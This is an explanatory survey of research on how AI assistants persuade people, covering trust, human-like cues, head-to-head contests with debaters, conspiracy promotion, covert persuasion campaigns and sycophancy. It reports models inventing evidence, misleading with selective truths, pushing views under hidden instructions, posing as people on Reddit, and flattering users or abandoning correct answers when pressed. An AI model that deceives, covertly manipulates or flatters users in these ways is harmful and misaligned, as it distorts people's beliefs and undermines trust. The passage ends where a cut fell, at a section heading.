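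People tend to trust others who share their opinions, and *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) found the same with AI. In the study, 1,000 people in Britain discussed a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich or the value of space exploration, with a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers told the model which side to take and whether to behave as an extravert or an introvert. Participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed with them.

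The formula shows how both can be true. Suppose the father, still at 30 with a precision of 4, talks to an assistant whose position is 40. He finds it sensible and gives it a precision of 4, which moves him to 35. An assistant at 80 that he trusts only a quarter as much moves him to 40. He moves twice as far for the source he trusts less because its position is much further from his own. But the assistant closer to his view leaves him surer of it, with a total precision of 8 instead of 5. Eder and colleagues measured where people stood before and after the conversation, so their results can't show this change in certainty.

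Random variation may also explain part of the difference. People who first give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. In this experiment, that would count as moving towards an opposing AI, or away from one that agreed. Every participant talked to a model, so the experiment had no control group for measuring how far opinions would have drifted without a conversation.

Matching the model's personality to the participant's had little effect. Introverts rated the introverted model as less competent and less trustworthy than extraverts did. Participants overall found the extraverted model warmer, but this did not make it more persuasive, at least in a conversation of a few minutes. The two versions moved opinions by almost the same amount, 0.198 and 0.200 on the researchers' scale.

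An AI can also display a belief by visibly changing it. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), a chatbot urged 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or balanced meals. For three-quarters of them, the chatbot was also trying to persuade a second chatbot, called Yuu, in the same conversation. Yuu raised doubts at first. In two groups, it agreed in the third of five turns, and one of these groups had chatted with Yuu about everyday habits beforehand. In a third group, which had also chatted with Yuu beforehand, it never agreed.

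Participants' acceptance rose sharply in the third turn, when Yuu came to agree with the persuader. By the end, those who had chatted with Yuu and seen it agree had changed their attitudes by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than those who had seen it stay sceptical. But neither group that saw Yuu agree differed significantly from the control group, which talked to the persuader alone. The group that saw Yuu stay sceptical changed 0.36 points less than the control group. The study's title therefore overstates the findings. The clearest effect was that people changed their attitudes less when their companion was sceptical, and part of the rise in the third turn may have been recovery from the doubts Yuu had raised earlier.

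The turn-by-turn scores also call for some caution. Participants gave them from the transcript after the conversation, and Sasaki and Inaba had trained them beforehand to spot whether the second chatbot had accepted the persuasion. This training may have drawn their attention to the moment the researchers wanted to study.

### Whether a more human-like believer persuades more

We might expect an AI to have more influence the more it resembles a person with beliefs. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) review research on the ethics of human-like chatbots and list cues that create this resemblance, including the word "I", phrases such as "I think" and "I understand", emotional language, names, voices and avatars. One explanation for why these cues produce trust is that people carry over habits from human conversation, even when they know they are using a machine. A polite reply that addresses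 what they just said makes the system seem attentive and well-meaning, so they listen less defensively and find the same words more credible.

Ferrario and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Klein, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which human-like cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on users' responses. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) add in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that such cues affect feelings, rapport and trust more than behaviour. The cues can also backfire by making a chatbot seem uncanny or making an angry customer angrier. Some human-like phrases reduce a reply's influence. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made users less likely to rely on wrong answers.

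*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) helps to separate the kinds of mind that people see in AI. In the study, 410 American adults judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then saw an answer supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their own. The answers actually came from earlier participants, and only 62 per cent were right. When the advice contradicted their answer, people switched in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy did not improve.

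The participants also rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was and how much it had each of 20 other mental capacities. Those who credited it with more intelligence, including memory, knowledge and reasoning, took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for experiences such as happiness or fear took it slightly less often. The data were about fifty times more probable if seeing ChatGPT as conscious had no link with taking its advice than if the link was positive. People who saw it as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they didn't take its advice more often. Studies that measure only self-reported trust may therefore overstate how much human-like cues matter.

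These are correlations, and they come from a quiz about populations. Colombatto and colleagues point out that a capacity for emotion might matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health. For example, a father worried about his daughter may want an adviser that seems to understand worry.

People's existing trust in AI may also matter. Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italian adults talk to an AI once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Convictions stayed largely stable, but people who trusted AI more reported larger changes of opinion. Those reports are weak evidence of actual change, since Eder and colleagues found that people judged the agreeable model more persuasive even though it had changed their opinions less. The Carrillo study's website also offered ready-made challenges to the AI in the first three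 rounds, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which may have reduced the AI's influence.

Seeming to have no opinion can even make an AI more persuasive. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Geoff Tomaino describes experiments with S. Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some thought they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, many people had described AI as unable to hold a real opinion, or as having a fixed one programmed in by its makers, and saw little point in trying to change its mind.

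The weighted average can include this effect if a person's own counterarguments count as further statements. Suppose the father thinks of an objection that points to 20, and gives both it and the assistant's 80 a precision of 2. He ends up at 40, but if he doesn't bother to object, he ends up at about 47. That is about seven points closer to the assistant's figure, although the assistant hasn't given a better argument or earned more trust.

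Many AI systems change their answers under pressure. All the models that Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla pressed on plain facts eventually gave way, even though nobody had offered them evidence. But to someone using AI at work, it can seem never to change its mind. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged it, the harder it defended its original answer. Someone who has had that experience may reasonably stop arguing, although the model's persistence was no evidence that it was right.

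Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four experiments by Zakary Tormala and Louise Lu of Stanford in which people read an argument against their own position on a policy. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers told some that an AI had written it and others that a person had. Readers were more open to the argument when they thought it came from an AI. They were also more willing to share it and look for more information, and they felt less hostile to the other side. They saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Readers can be open to an argument without accepting it. Tormala also notes that the findings would apply to inaccurate messages.

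Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Everyone debated the same chatbot, but some participants thought it was a human, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 7 among those who knew they were debating an AI. The researchers had expected a larger drop in the group that knew. There was no clear difference in how much the two groups argued back, so Tomaino's explanation did not apply in this setting.

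Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This could make the human label look more persuasive than it was if the doubters were also harder to persuade, though they resembled the other participants in age, education and initial belief. A similar experiment by Boissin and others, on conspiracy theories in general, found no meaningful difference between the labels. Other health research has found an advantage for human sources. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the effect. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that people rated AI-written vaccination messages above those from the CDC, the American public health agency, when they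 didn't know the source, but preferred the CDC's when they did.

People may particularly want a human source on health, but that can't fully explain why the results differ, since Walsh gives vaccination as an example of the issues in Tormala and Lu's experiments. Perceived neutrality is a more likely explanation. Tormala and Lu's readers thought the AI less biased than a person and were more open to it. Ballot and colleagues' participants thought the supposed human more neutral than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the human label's advantage. They gave those ratings after the debate, so some may have called their partner neutral because they had already been convinced.

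## Persuasion and manipulation: what experiments and field tests show

Suppose a company selling basic phones pays for the assistant and instructs it to talk the father out of buying a smartphone. How much could it change his mind, and would it have to mislead him to do so? Researchers have tested similar persuasion on tens of thousands of people, mostly on political opinions. The answers depend heavily on whether the person engages with the argument at all.

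### True reasons, selective truth and invented evidence

The assistant could truthfully tell the father that a basic phone costs less than a smartphone and still lets his daughter call home. This is persuasion, even though the company profits, because he can check both reasons and still reject them, for example if he decides that her friendships matter more. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that most real persuasion works this way. He compares a good persuader to a market maker, a trader who buys from one person, sells to another and earns a cut for making the exchange possible. Binder's case is theoretical, but if he is right, an AI that excelled at finding actions that benefit both its user and its owner could have a great deal of influence while being completely honest.

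Accurate but selective arguments are harder to classify. The assistant might accurately describe five studies that favour waiting and leave out the five that found no benefit. David Rand, an author of several of the experiments, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims can "still mislead by omission". Every advocate selects evidence, and the father would expect a salesman to do so. Selection becomes manipulation when the speaker uses it to create a false impression and the listener takes it for a fair summary. An assistant that poses as a neutral adviser while working for a phone company meets both conditions.

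If the assistant makes up a study, the father can't weigh the evidence because none exists. This is manipulation if the company asked for it or the model is lying. But models also state falsehoods by mistake, and a transcript rarely shows which has happened. The experiments therefore measure how accurate a model's claims are, not whether it meant to deceive.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

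*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest contest between human and machine persuaders, covering 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

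All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows each group's effect on agreement compared with the control, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

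| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

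When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its persuasive lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Normally, it answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups the researchers compared, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

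The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it made more claims, rather than because it was especially good at arguing. This is still a concern, because any assistant on a phone is just as fast. It also fits the definition of persuasion poorly, because a person could in principle inspect and reject each of 37 claims, but nobody does so in 14 minutes. In these conversations, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

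Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections. Tomaino found that people argue back less against an AI, but this could have added to the effect only if participants guessed they were talking to one. Opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, yet the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human one. Both effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

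The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people may treat pennies from a study differently from their own savings. The canvassers also had to type without pasting in prepared text, and professional fundraisers may depend on their voice and presence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the size of donations.

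### More claims, less accuracy

An earlier and larger set of experiments had already suggested that volume matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.3 points, and those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Models told to appeal to the person's moral values, or to listen patiently as canvassers do, were less persuasive than those given the plain instruction.

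Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate to 62 per cent, from 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate, in the average condition.

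The falsehoods look more like a by-product than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model, Llama-3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told reporters, as quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A likely explanation for the false claims is that a model told to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, the phone company could mislead the father unintentionally, just by telling the assistant to be convincing and give plenty of evidence.

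Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring AI arguments to the individual, a common focus of fears about AI persuasion. They gave the model the participant's starting opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age, sex and party, and trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found a similar result for tailored messages.

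In two versions of the comparison, a live exchange was 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, which contrasts with the result in *Testing theories*. Answering an objection a person has just raised also tailors the argument to them, and may persuade them more than tailoring it to their age. None of these experiments tested an assistant that could draw on months of someone's private messages.

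Training for persuasion mattered more than personal data. Having a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. A group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's cooperation and without being restricted by its safeguards.

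Elections are a harder test, since many voters have already made up their minds. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, people talked to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates in the United States, Canada or Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that more than 2,000 Americans took part, and that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About one person in 10 in those two countries, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a different voting intention afterwards. A third of the American effect remained a month later.

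These participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The warning gave them a chance to resist, which makes the result more impressive. But they had also agreed to hear the case for a candidate they disliked, which few voters do. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai say that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful, because they have more information on some matters than others.

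### Arguing for a falsehood

Reasonable people disagree about most of the political issues in these experiments. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) instead examines conspiracy theories, where one side is nearly always wrong. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The researchers judged about 91 per cent of the theories to be false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

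| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1 |

On average, then, truth had no consistent advantage. One participant began 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Standard GPT-4o agreed and invented evidence for it, and the participant ended the conversation 99 per cent sure. In the first experiment, people trusted AI more after it had promoted a conspiracy theory to them than after it had argued against one.

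Corrections worked. After participants had given their ratings, the researchers told them that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. The participant who had become 99 per cent sure dropped to 10 per cent. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. But this correction came immediately and addressed what each person had just read. Outside an experiment, people who believe something a chatbot made up seldom learn which of its sentences were false.

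Instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds but left it about as effective at debunking. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory but failed to do so, often because it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, where the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent as large as the standard model's.

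That last figure shows how persuasive selective truth can be. The instruction reduced explicitly false claims by about three-quarters, yet almost two-thirds of the effect remained when the model carried on. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A model can emphasise a suspicious coincidence, leave out the context and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion. Fact-checkers who check each claim separately will find little that is false. Results from the newer models also support this, since Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini and raised belief at least as much.

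An accuracy instruction protects people only if whoever writes the prompt includes it, and the phone company could leave it out. Developers can also build this restraint into the model itself, as GPT-5.2 shows. When prompts told it to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it generated arguments against the theories in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 per cent. Average belief in the theories fell by 14 points.

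Arguing for the truth also had more effect on what people were willing to share. Participants in the last experiment wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude, the model with the largest effect, argued for it, the share rose by only 8.8 points. People may hesitate to publicly endorse something they only half believe. The study covers only people who were undecided, so it can't show whether an AI could convert a firm sceptic or strengthen a believer's conviction.

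In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to ignore an unreliable assistant over repeated conversations. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When the researchers revealed the answer after each discussion, participants followed the reliable assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. When the researchers didn't reveal the answers, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded participants 48 per cent of the time and the one that was always right 38 per cent, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

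Truth helped only when participants were already very confident of their answer. The questions were deliberately hard. Students in a trial run got 47 per cent of them right when choosing between two options, so intuition was no protection. People may do better on familiar ground. In both studies, though, accuracy was restored by information from outside the conversation, either a correction or the right answer. The father will get neither, because nobody is going to tell him next week whether waiting until fourteen was correct.

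### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users decide what to talk about. They built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly told the assistant to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally, for instance in a conversation about jobs or savings.

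Eight weeks of the stealth campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), or about 0.05 points on the five-point scale. A second group used an unmodified assistant throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the stealth campaign would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the single conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

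The assistant had few chances to discuss basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the targeted users had seen it do so. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the app, but 40 per cent of users still never encountered the subject. The researchers had picked basic income because it relates to many everyday questions. By comparison, only 0.04 per cent of conversations were about abortion.

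A lack of openings explains only part of the tenfold difference. The secret instruction raised the share of users who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those users was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 divided by 0.51). That is about a fifth of the effect of close to 0.36 that we would expect if missed openings explained the whole difference. Reaching fewer users therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two, and a weaker message for a factor of five. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

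The comparison also slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect as soon as it ended, while some stealth messages were weeks old when they measured theirs. Among users whose chats gave the assistant an opening to raise the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of a persuasive conversation was 0.14. This is only a hint that fading matters, because those users selected themselves by what they chose to talk about. But in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would still be well above the stealth assistant's.

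Even this light intervention made targeted users slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though their use had not measurably fallen by the end of the experiment.

### Why reach matters

A campaign's effect on average opinion is the share of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on each of them. If a conversation adds 21 percentage points to support for a policy but only 1 per cent of people have it, average support rises by 0.21 points. The campaign would have to reach nearly 5 per cent of people to raise the average by one point. Reaching that many seems hard. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked for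 a voting recommendation.

This is why Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, has doubts about large effects. He accepts the laboratory results but thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but modest given that the arguments cost almost nothing to produce.

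Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. His best evidence comes from a campaign in the 2026 American midterms that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of them replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If everyone who replied moved by 21 points, which is generous for a real election, average support among the voters texted would rise by 0.36 points. If only the long conversations worked, and they made up 15 per cent of the replies, it would rise by about 0.05 points.

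Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls in the midterms because they paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This comparison covers advertisements rather than conversations, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. An effect of a few tenths of a point would not show up in it, but could still decide a close race. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, in which none of the five operations gained a real audience. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and more successful ones may have been better hidden.

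One field experiment does suggest large effects. Linch describes how researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. They also lied, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch argues that this makes the study more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate ends will have no scruples either. But everyone on the forum had come to hear counterarguments, so the accounts never had to win anyone's attention. Linch still rates AI's overall persuasiveness as somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional.

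Simon and Tadepalli are probably right about mass political persuasion by today's methods, but their argument doesn't apply to every use of a persuasive AI. Average effects matter in an election, whereas a scammer who reaches a thousand people needs to persuade only one to hand over their savings. Simon himself lists scams, cults and dangerous health decisions among the possible harms. Tadepalli's analysis leaves out AI that controls a platform's recommendations, which would not have to argue with anyone to influence them.

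The field test also has limits, several of which Velez and colleagues acknowledge. They changed only the assistant's instructions, and did not train it to persuade or give it slanted sources. They studied one policy for eight weeks, with users who knew they were in a study, while a company could slant answers on many subjects for years. These limits mean the test may understate how far an assistant could shift opinions. It may overstate the effect on some subjects, since opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate would be harder to move than opinions on basic income.

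The most important difference between the eight-week campaign and the father's case is that he asked the assistant directly whether his daughter should have a phone, so it did not have to wait for an opening. Velez and colleagues tested something close to this before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which either gave a balanced account or followed a hidden instruction to favour social media. The hidden instruction moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the campaign, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The campaign also did not test an assistant that agrees with its users, because the stealth instruction always told it to argue against them or, if they were neutral, to take a side.

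## When an AI confirms what a user already believes

Unlike the stealth assistant, commercial assistants tend to err by agreeing with their users. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to sacrifice accuracy to agree with or flatter the user. It can exploit a person's beliefs even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the father asks, "I think she's ready for a phone, don't you?" The assistant agrees and gives two reasons. He thinks he now has a second opinion, but the assistant got that opinion from his question.

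The usual explanation is that people who rate a model's answers during training tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree with users. Users then treat that agreement as independent support for their views. There is evidence for each part of this explanation, but raters' preferences may contribute less than people usually assume.

### How models learn to agree

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known evidence on preference training, the part of post-training that uses people's rankings of answers. This evidence, from Sharma and colleagues (2023), showed that sycophancy was widespread in the assistants of the time, and that both people and the automatic scorers trained on people's choices often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer.

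In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of release because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, users attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Futurism reports that OpenAI and Google face lawsuits blaming sycophantic chatbots for financial ruin, psychological harm and deaths.

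However, ratings may not be the main source of this habit. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. In one test, they gave the model a user's background and opinions and asked it to take a side on a question of politics, philosophy or language technology. The table shows how often the model sided with the user, with 50 per cent being neutral.

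| Model | After pretraining | After example conversations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

The models already tended to agree with the user when they had only learned to continue text. Yang and colleagues ran two more tests, one on whether models abandon correct answers under pressure and one on whether they flatter people who ask for advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

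Raters still tended to prefer agreement. In all three model families, the answers they chose matched the model's internal pattern for sycophancy more closely than the ones they rejected. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many example conversations as comparisons, and the examples were about as sycophantic on average. Yang and colleagues therefore place more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the examples. However, larger models wrote many of the examples, and developers had put those models through preference training too, so human ratings may have shaped the small models indirectly.

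### How often current models give way

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in ten-turn conversations. Another model played a user who repeated a request, cited personal experience or pushed back, and a third model judged the transcript. Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in the fewest of the 390 scenarios (26.2 per cent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash in the most (64.4 per cent), with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 per cent. The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position when the user merely insisted.

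Of the failures the judge cited, 94 per cent came after the first reply, so a user who checks only the opening answer would miss nearly all of them. These figures don't estimate how often sycophancy happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke it. When they had two versions of a scenario, they also preferred the one that a DeepSeek model had failed.

Results also depend heavily on the test. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) compares how often 17 models reversed their stance on a topic. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate, at 5.3 per cent of topics, while Mistral 7B reversed on 55.7 per cent. More capable models generally reversed less often. Yet a later Gemini Flash model had the worst score of the eight models in FIGS, so a model's sycophancy rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

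A model can also agree with views that the user never stated. Penn State describes research in which models mirrored people's political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. A model can therefore agree with the father even if he doesn't ask a leading question, as long as his earlier messages revealed his opinion.

### What agreement does to people's judgement

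*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 Americans. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people briefly discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to affirm the person's view, told it to challenge that view, or gave it no instruction. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

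*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and people 4.04 points more certain. The challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, so the experiment shows that a sycophantic model can make attitudes more extreme, not that the standard model was doing this to people who discussed politics with it.

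The third experiment separated flattery from information. An affirming chatbot that supplied facts left people with more extreme attitudes than a challenging one that supplied facts. When neither chatbot supplied facts, the two had similar effects on attitudes. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable for people, but the one-sided selection of facts was what shifted their opinions. People also saw the affirming chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, so their sense of bias did not protect them from the chatbot that selected facts to suit them.

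Personal conflicts produced larger effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. These rates exclude replies without an explicit verdict. On general advice questions, the typical model gave a clear verdict in only 885 of 3,027 cases.

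Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between the endorsing and the critical AI on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
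|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had used the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had used the endorsing one. Part of the reason may be that the endorsing AI's replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

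A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to these judgements. This is evidence against the idea that a friendly persona makes a reply much more influential, at least after a single exchange. Labelling a reply as AI made no difference either, although people rated replies with that label less trustworthy. People who saw the adviser as objective changed their judgements more, and participants often described the endorsing AI as "objective" or "fair".

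None of the three experiments included a neutral reply, because readers tended to take neutral answers as approval. The differences therefore reflect both the endorsing AI making people surer of themselves and the critical AI making them doubt themselves. In the political experiments, which had a control group, these two effects were similar in size. The evidence on dependence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. People who met the endorsing AI rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to return to it, but they only stated an intention to return, after one session. Their preference still gives companies a commercial reason to keep the AI's tendency to endorse users' views.

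### How a logical user can spiral

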